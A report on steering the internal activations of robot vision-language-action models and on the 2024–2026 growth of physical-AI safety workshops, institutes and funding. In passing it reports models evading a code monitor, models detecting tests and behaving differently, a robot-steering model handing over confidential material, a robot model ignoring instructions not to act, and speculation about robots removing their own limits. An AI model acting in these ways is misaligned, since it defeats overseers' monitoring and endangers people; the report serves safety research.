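Besides training a robot's model or filtering its movements, engineers can change the model's internal activations while the robot runs, if they know what those activations mean.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a model represent which concepts. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that appears when a language model writes about the Golden Gate Bridge, then test the pattern by changing it. If strengthening it makes the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations, the pattern helps produce the text rather than just appearing alongside it. Steering is making the same kind of change to get a desired behaviour.

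### Matching vectors to words

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) describe their method as the first framework for interpreting and steering VLAs through their internal representations. The four researchers, including the reachability researcher Claire Tomlin, work at Berkeley. Häon had learned about mechanistic interpretability as an AI safety fellow in Cambridge in 2023.

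They took the technique from research on language models. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network inside most language models and VLAs, contains a feed-forward block with the output

FFN(*x*) = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ

Here *x* is the list of numbers entering the block. Each neuron *i* has a value vector *v*ᵢ, which is the same for every input, and an activation *m*ᵢ(*x*), which depends on the input and determines how much of the vector the neuron adds.

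A language model turns its final internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Häon and colleagues applied the same conversion to each value vector to see which tokens it made most probable. For one of OpenVLA's roughly 352,000 value vectors, the top five tokens were all spellings of "up".

The next step is to group vectors with similar meanings. In one version, a program averages the embeddings (numerical representations) of each vector's top tokens, clusters vectors with similar averages and picks the cluster closest to a word such as "up". For tests on a physical robot, the team instead hand-picked six vectors whose top ten tokens most often contained a keyword, such as "low".

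While the robot acts, the program sets the activation of every neuron in the group to a fixed number, such as 10, regardless of what the camera shows. All other neurons work as usual.

### Word meanings after robot training

During a task, a VLA like OpenVLA outputs only movement tokens, so robot training might have erased the meanings the model learned from text. To check, Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer of π₀ and of PaliGemma, the VLM it is based on. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a pattern. The two models had similar shares of meaningful vectors. The team reports that robot training had rewired less than 25% of the neurons to predict actions.

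Fine-tuning for a particular robot had a similarly narrow effect. The team compared π₀-FAST, a version of π₀ that outputs actions as tokens, before and after training on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. Nearly all the significant changes involved movement tokens, and common words from the task instructions became slightly more frequent.

### Tests of height and speed

The simulated tests used OpenVLA on ten long household tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark. Steering with "fast" vectors produced movements 27.7% larger on average than steering with "slow" vectors, and 148.5% larger in the most extreme setting. Raising "up" vectors in all layers moved the arm about 14 times as far as raising them in only the first half of the layers.

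For the physical tests, the team fine-tuned π₀-FAST on 75 recordings of a UR5 arm putting a toy penguin in a basket, and on 120 of the arm putting a toy seal on a plate. The team deliberately varied the height or speed of the movements in the recordings, but the instructions did not mention this. Over ten runs per condition, the "low" vectors gave the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the slowest movements. Results with the "high" and "fast" vectors were about the same as without steering. Six random vectors had little effect, and adding the keyword to the instruction had less effect than steering.

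The team suggests that the model may already have treated its normal path as high and fast. Ambiguous word lists are another possible reason. Two of the six "low" vectors also had "high" among their top tokens, so they may represent height in general.

The speed result is weaker than it sounds because the arm executed only the unsteered actions, while the program recorded what the steered model would have done at each step. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, 2026) also notes that the Berkeley team did not report whether the steered robots completed their tasks.

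### Fixed steering and failed tasks

In later tests, strong steering often made the robot fail. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered a fine-tuned OpenVLA at fixed strengths. Task success fell from 71.4% without steering to as low as 1.8%. In one example, the arm was supposed to put a mug in a microwave, but steering lifted it so high that it hit the top.

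They replaced the fixed steering strength with a feedback controller, a standard tool in robotics. It measures the gap between the current height and the target, which was twice the starting height, and sets the strength from the gap's size, accumulated total and rate of change. If the arm starts at 10 centimetres, the gap shrinks from 8 centimetres at a height of 12 to 1 centimetre at 19, so the push weakens as the arm rises. A second controller, trained with reinforcement learning that also rewarded task success, completed 73.9% of tasks when steering height and 76.1% when steering speed.

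Babu and colleagues also explain that speed is harder to steer than height because the model computes each action from the current observation alone, so no single pass through it contains the arm's speed. This usually isn't a problem when steering language models, because earlier words remain in the input.

Tcheng and Zhu tried the Berkeley method on a newer version of OpenVLA, using 20 "up" neurons. At strength 10, the robot carried objects about 7 millimetres lower on average in two tasks, and its success rate on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 63%. At strength 20, it completed almost nothing. Their own method uses reinforcement learning to find a small change to the weights, with as few as eight trainable numbers. With 256 numbers, it raised objects by 65 millimetres, but success on the other tasks was 54%. Scaling the change down to 60% kept about half of the height gain and raised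 success to 93%. Tcheng and Zhu call this "steering", but it changes weights, so it is closer to SafeVLA's safety training. Their reward is carry height, and their constraint is a minimum success rate.

### Measuring a feature before changing it

At Stanford, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, dropped the word lists. They recorded a VLA's activations during ordinary runs, labelled each run with the feature they cared about, such as how high the arm lifted an object, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the feature:

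predicted feature = *W* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the layer's activation averaged over all tokens, and *W* and *b* come from the fit. The controller leaves the model alone while the prediction is within a chosen range. If it goes above the maximum, the controller adds

(maximum − prediction) × *W* / |*W*|²

which is the smallest change that brings the prediction back to the limit. Suppose the activation had only two numbers, (1, 3), with *W* = (3, 4) and *b* = 0. The predicted lift is 15 centimetres. If the limit is 10, the controller adds −5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The activation becomes (0.4, 2.2), and the formula predicts exactly 10.

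The team tested this on π₀.₅, with 100 simulated runs for the wine bottle and 50 runs per method on a physical arm for the other tasks. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted.

| Wanted behaviour | No steering | Changed prompt | Häon and colleagues' method | Buurmeijer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
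| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The intervention added about 1% to the computing time. Each of the two perfect scores comes from only 50 runs, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. Those runs were scored only on picking up the right object, not on finishing the task. In the grasping tests, about a quarter of runs went wrong even though the controller kept every prediction in range, because the formula only approximates what the robot will do.

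The same study tested whether the Berkeley method could control the arm's height. The method kept the arm below 10 centimetres in about 74% of runs but never kept it above 20 centimetres. This is consistent with the results on the UR5, where "low" worked and "high" did not.

### Sparse autoencoders and memorized demonstrations

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder deals with this by learning a set of directions, called features, and rebuilding each activation from only a few of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes testing a feature by fixing its activation at a large value while the model runs. Häon and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders because the method needs a lot of data, which is scarce in robotics.

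Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on π₀.₅ and OpenVLA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. A researcher studying a chatbot can look at the sentences that activate a feature most. To interpret a feature in a robot model, the team had to compare its activity over time with events such as a grasp. They counted how many recordings activated the feature and how often it switched on in each one. A feature that switches on at every grasp in many scenes is general, while one that stays on through a single recording probably reflects memorization of that recording.

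Most of the features were memorized sequences from particular demonstrations. Some were general, and steering these changed the robot's behaviour in line with their meaning across different tasks and scenes. Fine-tuning on small robot datasets increased memorization, whereas larger and more varied datasets such as DROID led to more general features. A company that adapts a model to its own robot with a hundred demonstrations may therefore have fewer general features to steer.

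Language-model tools needed other changes too. For *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five VLAs. In the original OpenVLA, replacing the activations at any layer but the last with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced task success to zero, because a small error can select the wrong movement token. In π₀.₅, averaging activations over the 50 positions of a planned movement before reconstructing them cut success from 81% to 3%, although the reconstruction looked accurate by the usual measure. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. GR00T N1.5 did slightly better with averaging, so a setting that works on one VLA can fail on another.

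### Inside diffusion action modules

Häon and colleagues steered the language-model part of VLAs that output actions as tokens. Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π₀.₅, which has a separate action module that uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion. They steered only its VLM and left the action module to future work.

Grant and colleagues intervened inside the action modules. They recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them at each step while the robot faced a different task. In simulation, π₀.₅ followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of cases. GR00T N1.5 did so in 57.0% of cases when the team compared actions and 6.7% when they compared the speed and direction of the hand.

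They repeated the experiment with π₀.₅ on a physical UR10e arm. The arm did the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size produced the recorded task in one of 48 runs. When the team moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 runs and closed even if nothing was there. The action module had stored a location in the workspace rather than the idea of picking up a particular object.

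Researchers can therefore control these modules by overwriting a whole computation, but precise changes are harder. In most layers of the action modules of both π₀.₅ and GR00T, removing a single feature cut success by at least half in 40% or more of feature-task pairs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses similar replacement experiments in the action modules of π₀.₅ and a newer GR00T to find where they process language.

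### Steering speed and steering safety

A slower arm is safer in one respect, since halving its speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter. But engineers can limit speed directly at the motors, without interpreting the model. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that clipping the commanded movement worked well for limits on height. Häon and colleagues warn that a "slow" group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Three of the six vectors in their "slow" group had "safe" as their main word, but they measured an effect on speed, not on whether the robot avoided a hazard.

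Steering has a clearer advantage for choices that a limit on movement can't express, such as which object to pick up. But the Stanford researchers decided beforehand that the fork was the wrong object and fitted a formula for that task. The model did not work out that metal is dangerous in a blender. A formula trained on forks and bananas might not help with a spoon, and the team says its method does not guarantee safety.

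Safety steering in chatbots often targets refusal, and *Steering to Say No* (2026) extends this to vision-language models. VLAs may have little refusal behaviour to strengthen. When Grant and colleagues told π₀.₅ not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. A simple classifier could still identify the type of instruction from each language-capable model's activations. Because the models didn't act on this information, the survival of word meanings after robot training is weak evidence that a VLA will use them to avoid harm.

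Someone also has to decide when to steer. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports more than 40 trials with a real navigating robot, in which an operator waited for the robot to fail and then steered the model to reason before acting. This improved the success rate, but an operator who steps in only after a failure can't prevent an injury caused by that failure.

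### Borrowing from language models, and what went back

Steering meets the definition of a shared method because roboticists took it from research on language models, measured its effects on simulated and physical robots, and added feedback control and new ways to interpret features. PAISI was right to list it as a transfer with results, although the results so far concern height, speed, grasps and object choice. But *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) says the tools "do not transfer cleanly" because robot actions aren't readable and researchers can test a change only by running the robot.

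There is much less evidence that research on the inside of robot models has influenced work on language models. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller came from a language-model paper that Amo Alonso had co-written, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which reuses Swann and colleagues' measures of generality, is about robot models. Karnik and Bansal's reachability method for steering language models came from control theory, not from studying the inside of VLAs. The Stanford work appeared at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2026, so interpretability researchers have had a chance to use it. Feedback control seems the most useful thing for them to borrow, since a chatbot's tone can also drift over a long conversation, but Babu and colleagues tested it on OpenVLA, not on a chatbot.

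## 2024 to 2026: workshops, a symposium and a new institute

Much of the borrowing between robotics and alignment research seems to have happened through papers, without the researchers meeting. Workshops offer a different kind of evidence because their programmes list participants by name. Since late 2024, universities and conferences have held a series of meetings on the safety of robots that use foundation models. Most people on the programmes came from robotics, although many of the topics came from research on chatbots.

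### Alignment topics at robotics conferences

One of the earliest events was Princeton University's *Princeton Symposium on Safe Deployment of Foundation Models in Robotics* (2024), a free one-day event on 4 November 2024. The announcement described the problem as ensuring the "safety and alignment of robotic systems" when nobody can see how the models inside them reach decisions. AI at Princeton hosted the symposium and invited experts from universities and industry, according to Princeton University. The university's notices don't name the speakers, so it is unclear from them how many worked on alignment. Princeton's strength was in robotics. Anirudha Majumdar, who co-wrote the KnowNo and ASIMOV papers there, works with NVIDIA, Toyota Research and Google DeepMind, according to Princeton Engineering's *Majumdar and Wissa are leading growth humanity driven robotics* (2026).

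In May 2025, ICRA, a large annual robotics conference, held a full-day workshop called *Safely Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models in Robotics* (2025). Its listing mentions "misaligned behaviors" alongside misread images and slow responses. In their *Call for Papers*, the organisers asked for work on "post-training preference alignment" and "embodied red teaming", both terms from chatbot research. One session, called "Alignment and Generalization", included a talk on using a reward to adjust a robot's movement model to human preferences. The short talks covered work closer to traditional robotics, including the filter from Munich that keeps a cup of water away from a laptop.

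The next month, RSS (Robotics: Science and Systems), a smaller robotics conference, held a half-day workshop in Los Angeles on generative AI and reliable robots. The organisers asked whether language models can be trusted to enforce a robot's safety, and how to stop automated attacks by these models. Three of the four invited speakers were roboticists. The fourth, Saadia Gabriel of UCLA, spoke about simulating social behaviour among groups of language models.

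Traditional robot safety researchers still held their own meetings. *Building Safe Robots* (2025), at IROS, another robotics conference, had talks on how much force causes a person pain or injury and on limiting the energy of a robot's contact with people. NeurIPS (2025), a machine learning conference, had a workshop on embodied systems whose organisers worried that robots still operate as "black boxes".

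The 2026 meetings spent more time on attacks and on what safety means. George Pappas spoke at a workshop on semantics and reliable robots at ICRA (2026) about jailbreaking robots that use language models and how to defend them. In Japan that August, RO-MAN's half-day *Besafe* (2026) meeting was to bring together robotics, AI, cognitive science and ethics to discuss what "safe enough" means.

RSS had two workshops on the subject in July 2026. *Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should never break an egg while shopping but has to break one to cook an omelette. A knife moving near someone's hand may also feel too risky to one person and acceptable to another, even if it touches neither. One of the five discussion themes was what roboticists can learn about safety from work on language models, and which problems are unique to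 robots. The other workshop listed by RSS (2026), "Trustworthy Embodied Foundation Models", contrasted safety by design (roughly, better training data and objectives) with safety by practice (roughly, monitoring, red teaming and recovery). This is also the dispute between safety training and external guards.

### Bremen, August 2026

A two-day workshop on "Safe Physical AI" in Bremen, part of the general AI conference IJCAI (2026), had the broadest mix of fields. Its call invited researchers in robotics, deep learning, AI safety, planning and governance. The preliminary schedule had room for 16 short papers and 20 to 24 two-minute talks.

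Alignment researchers would recognise some of the topics on the list, such as mechanistic interpretability and "monitoring and evaluation of untrusted models". The second comes from AI control, a branch of safety research on how to get useful work from a model that may be working against its users. The organisers extended the idea to "untrusted hardware", which chatbot developers rarely have to consider. The list also includes control theory, law and philosophy.

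### Counting the people on the programmes

The table counts the organisers and speakers at each meeting whose programme names them, by home field. Home field is based on the job title, research area or talk title in the programme, or on the person's published work if the programme gives only a university. Robotics includes control theory and self-driving cars. "Alignment or AI safety" covers people who mainly study whether general AI models are safe, or what happens inside them. Everything else, from law to other branches of AI, counts as "other".

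| Meeting and group counted | People | Robotics or control | Alignment or AI safety | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRA, May 2025, keynote speakers | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| RSS, June 2025, organisers and speakers | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| RSS, July 2026, generalist robots, organisers | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| IJCAI, August 2026, organisers and speakers | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| IJCAI, August 2026, programme committee | 17 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
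| CoRL, November 2026, speakers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Forty-eight people filled these 52 places. Andrea Bajcsy appears on three of the programmes, and Marco Pavone of Stanford and NVIDIA and Haruki Nishimura of Toyota Research Institute appear on two each. Only three of the 48 count as alignment or AI safety researchers. They are Justin Shenk of Redwood Research, who evaluates risks from advanced AI models; Thomas Fel of Harvard and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models; and Alexander Robey.

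Robey's classification is debatable. He earned his doctorate at Penn Engineering and organised the Bremen workshop from a machine learning department, but he is known for jailbreaking both chatbots and robots. Vikas Sindhwani of Google DeepMind has "alignment" in his job title, but he counts under robotics because the title is about robots. Reclassifying either man would not change the overall pattern.

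The numbers support the sceptical view that these events were robotics meetings with a few alignment guests. Most of the organisers, who chose the topics, work on robots. The largest group outside robotics consisted of 17 lawyers, ethicists and researchers in other parts of AI, 11 of whom were on the Bremen committee.

The count includes only people named on programmes, not audiences, and some programmes list only organisers or only speakers. It also assigns each person to one field, which hides those who work in both. Bajcsy describes her research as uniting machine learning with control theory, and her group's work on guardrails for language-model agents is closer to alignment than any other work counted under robotics. Topics also moved between the fields more readily than people did. A roboticist can learn red teaming from papers and run a session on it without inviting anyone from a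 chatbot company.

### An alignment workshop without robots

FAR.AI brought over 300 researchers to San Diego on 1 and 2 December 2025 for an alignment workshop. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* describes 33 talks, including the opening remarks and a fireside chat, none about robots. The talks covered sabotage by AI models, jailbreaks, cybersecurity, benchmarks, persuasion and whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning.

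Some of the material would have been useful to roboticists. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued for testing interpretability research on concrete safety goals, and cited work by Anthropic in which simple steering outperformed more complex methods. Häon and colleagues had by then published their steering experiments on a robot arm. Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model trying to get harmful code past a monitor still succeeded 6% of the time when the monitor was limited to a 1% false alarm rate. Robot guardrails address a similar problem and involve a similar trade-off, since they have to catch dangerous actions without stopping the robot constantly.

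One workshop is not enough evidence to judge a whole field. An AI safety conference accepted the ReGuard paper from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, and an interpretability workshop accepted Stanford's work on steering VLAs. Roboticists submitted both papers, whereas the robotics meetings invited people from AI safety, though only a few.

### The Physical AI Safety Institute's case

Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, two of the Berkeley researchers who steered OpenVLA, launched the Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI) in July 2026 to bring more people into this work. PAISI is a San Francisco nonprofit that started with a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. In its white paper, the institute argues that the safety of robot foundation models is important, neglected and tractable, three criteria that funders in effective altruism use to choose causes.

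One argument for the importance of robot alignment is that a capable robot that is misaligned or jailbroken could do physical harm directly, whereas a chatbot would have to persuade a person to do it. Robots also need to run their models on board, because a lost connection or a slow reply could cause an accident. A company has less control over a model inside a customer's robot than over one on its own servers, and the customer could fine-tune away the model's safeguards.

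PAISI is more concerned about models that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use than about clumsy robots. It cites success rates of around 80 to 90% for current models in controlled tests, and expects companies to fix the remaining failures because nobody would buy the robots otherwise. Its example of such harm is an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave it to the user. According to PAISI, the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. The experiment is an early demonstration, but it shows that caution trained in one medium can fail to carry over to another. Grant and colleagues found the same problem when π₀.₅ ignored instructions not to act.

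PAISI also argues, more speculatively, that the most advanced AI may eventually come from robot models, either because learning through a body proves important for intelligence or because robotics forces progress on learning from little data. On this view, safety researchers who study only language models are unknowingly betting that it won't. PAISI's case doesn't depend on this argument.

The case for tractability rests on the three transfers: steering, learned reachability, and tests based on constitutions. PAISI fairly calls each of them "an existence proof", since each shows only that a transfer is possible. PAISI also warns that many interpretability tools may not work on diffusion-based action modules.

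### A fellowship modelled on MATS

PAISI plans to run a 12-week fellowship rather than a research lab. Mentors would lead small groups on topics such as attacks on robot models, monitors that run while a robot works, and whether safe behaviour learned in simulation carries over to physical robots. Fellows would receive a stipend, computing time and access to robots. The fellowship is modelled on MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers.

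PAISI argues that five good researchers on a permanent team would probably have done good work elsewhere, while a fellowship could train thirty people a year and send them to robotics companies, AI developers and universities. The fellowship's benefit depends on the fellows staying in safety work. PAISI believes that many young roboticists now work on making robots more capable because there is no organised way into safety research. If the main reason is that robotics companies pay well and hire quickly, a 12-week course will do less.

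A robot fellowship is also harder to run than the programme it copies. PAISI points out that a researcher studying chatbots can often start with paid access to a model and an ordinary graphics card, while robot research needs machines, simulators and the computing power to train movement models. An online course is to follow in 2027. PAISI says it will measure its success mainly by how many people new to the subject are working on it, which is easy to count but would not show whether robots had become safer.

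PAISI also wants to hold two workshops a year, which it compares to FAR.AI's series for alignment researchers. It writes that robotics conferences almost exclusively cover capabilities and discuss safety mostly in the narrow sense of collisions and force. The ICRA and RSS workshops of 2025 and 2026 are counterexamples to the claim about safety. The claim that nobody had held such meetings regularly is better supported, since the Bremen workshop, the RO-MAN workshop and PAISI's own were all the first of their kind.

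PAISI's workshop will take place at CoRL, the Conference on Robot Learning, in Austin on 12 November 2026. The call for papers, Häon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*, invited four-page papers on interpretability, jailbreaks of robots, monitoring, safety benchmarks and ways to carry over the guarantees of control theory, as well as negative results, by 1 October. It names the four speakers in the table and says every accepted paper will appear as a poster. An August list of workshops from CoRL (2026) has 18 titles, none of them about safety. The list was probably incomplete, since it omits PAISI's workshop, but it gives an idea of the other organisers' interests, which include dexterous hands, simulation and video models.

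### Does safety funding round to zero?

PAISI counts over $18.7 billion raised by companies that build robot foundation models. It writes that, to its knowledge, dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero".

At least one programme, run by DARPA, is dedicated to finding ways to assure the safety of robots that run on foundation models and take instructions in ordinary language. DARPA closed its call for proposals on 13 January 2025, and the work is now under way. Weslan Hansen reported for MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that each award was worth up to $300,000 for a year-long study and that DARPA preferred individual researchers to teams.

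Penn Engineering lists an award from this programme, called SAFRON, among the funding sources for *Beyond alignment*, the *Science Robotics* paper on safeguards that depend on context. It also lists Coefficient Giving and several grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Both public and philanthropic money had therefore reached the subject, so "zero" is wrong if it means that no funder had ever paid for this work.

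The claim is much more accurate as a statement about scale. If DARPA had made 20 awards of the maximum size, they would total $6 million, or about 0.03% of $18.7 billion. Any total below $50 million rounds to zero at the nearest $0.1 billion, and it would take 167 such awards to reach $50 million.

The comparison is rough on both sides. About $10.8 billion of the $18.7 billion went to companies that PAISI classes as humanoid makers, which also have to pay for motors, hands and factories. The other group includes World Labs, for which robotics is only one of several uses. The safety side leaves out company spending that doesn't appear as grants, such as Google DeepMind's pay for staff to write the ASIMOV benchmarks, train its planner on physical limits and lead work on robot safety. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme also paid for related work, although its scope is wider than robots.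 A more careful claim is that outside funders have spent very little on the safety of robot foundation models, and that nobody has published a figure for what companies spend.

### Convergent Robotics and a second call for help

Later in 2026, a second group appealed to the same readers. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson launched Convergent Robotics, an independent research lab, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many AI safety researchers and donors use. Benjamin Alt, of the University of Bremen, was the main contact for the Bremen workshop and is technical director of the AICOR Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The three agree with PAISI's arguments and want to work with it. PAISI trains people, while Convergent Robotics plans to attack existing robot models on physical hardware to find out how they fail.

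Their reason for using real robots comes from alignment research, which has found that language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. In San Diego, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that the rate had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Alt and colleagues expect robot models to learn to detect simulators in the same way, because a simulated kitchen looks different from a real one. They offer no evidence that any robot model does this yet. If one did, safety results from simulation, such as SafeVLA's, would be weaker evidence of how a robot behaves in a house.

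Alt and colleagues also worry about larger harms than the robotics workshops discuss. A robot with hands might remove its own hardware limits or build other robots. Whoever owns the fleets could gain enormous economic power, and a coup would need fewer willing soldiers. Alt and colleagues call these their current intuitions, and today's robots are not close to being able to do such things. These concerns are familiar from debates about advanced AI in general, but here at least one of the people raising them is a roboticist.

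PAISI expects buyers to reject robots that often hurt people by accident, but Alt and colleagues point to British factories in the 1830s, where many workers lost fingers and hands to machines before regulation caught up. Factory owners bought machines that put their workers at risk, whereas people who buy home robots face the risk themselves. On that reasoning, market pressure would protect people better in homes than in warehouses.

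Another forum post, *Open questions in physical AI safety*, expresses doubt that tools from either field will transfer intact. Software developers can run an AI agent in a sealed copy of its environment, pause it and undo what it did. A simulation only approximates a robot's surroundings, and nobody can undo a burn the robot causes. Stopping a robot can also be dangerous, since a drone falls if its motors stop. Robots in a fleet that run the same model may all make the same mistake at once.

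This is compatible with PAISI's three transfers, because every technique that reached robots needed changes on the way. The two positions differ in emphasis. PAISI stresses that the changes are quick enough for a newcomer to publish within a year, while the post stresses how much remains unsolved afterwards. The post goes too far when it claims that almost nothing guards a robot's decisions, because RoboGuard and CORE do, although both are research systems.

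### Papers written together

Joint papers are better evidence of contact than attendance. The clearest example is *Beyond alignment*, by Robey and colleagues, which brought together researchers from robotics, machine learning and AI safety. In this case, the collaboration led to the meeting. The paper came out in April 2026, before the Bremen workshop, where Robey was an organiser and Pappas was an invited speaker.

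Government AI safety bodies have also taken part. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways of controlling robots that run on foundation models to reduce physical risks. Ten of the eleven researchers worked at the University of Tokyo, and the other, Akiko Murakami, was at Japan's AI Safety Institute.

According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop, the need for safe autonomous robots and control systems was the catalyst for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a US programme that funds AI safety research in general. The report also covers the safety of people who talk to chatbots and doctors who rely on AI advice. This is a rare case of robotics influencing the rest of AI safety, although it affected research funding rather than techniques.

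The organisers of the July 2026 RSS workshop on generalist robots planned to turn its discussions into a community position paper on how to define and measure safety. All seven organisers are roboticists, so how much the paper is a joint effort with alignment researchers will depend on who else signs it.

Shared benchmarks are further off, although for its later workshops PAISI has proposed challenges open to people from either field. In one, teams would get a robot model and recordings of its behaviour, and try to find the model's internal features that represent fragile objects or a person nearby. PAISI would lend the teams computing time, score their answers against hidden labels and test the finalists' work on physical robots. Häon has called for papers for the Austin workshop without mentioning a challenge.
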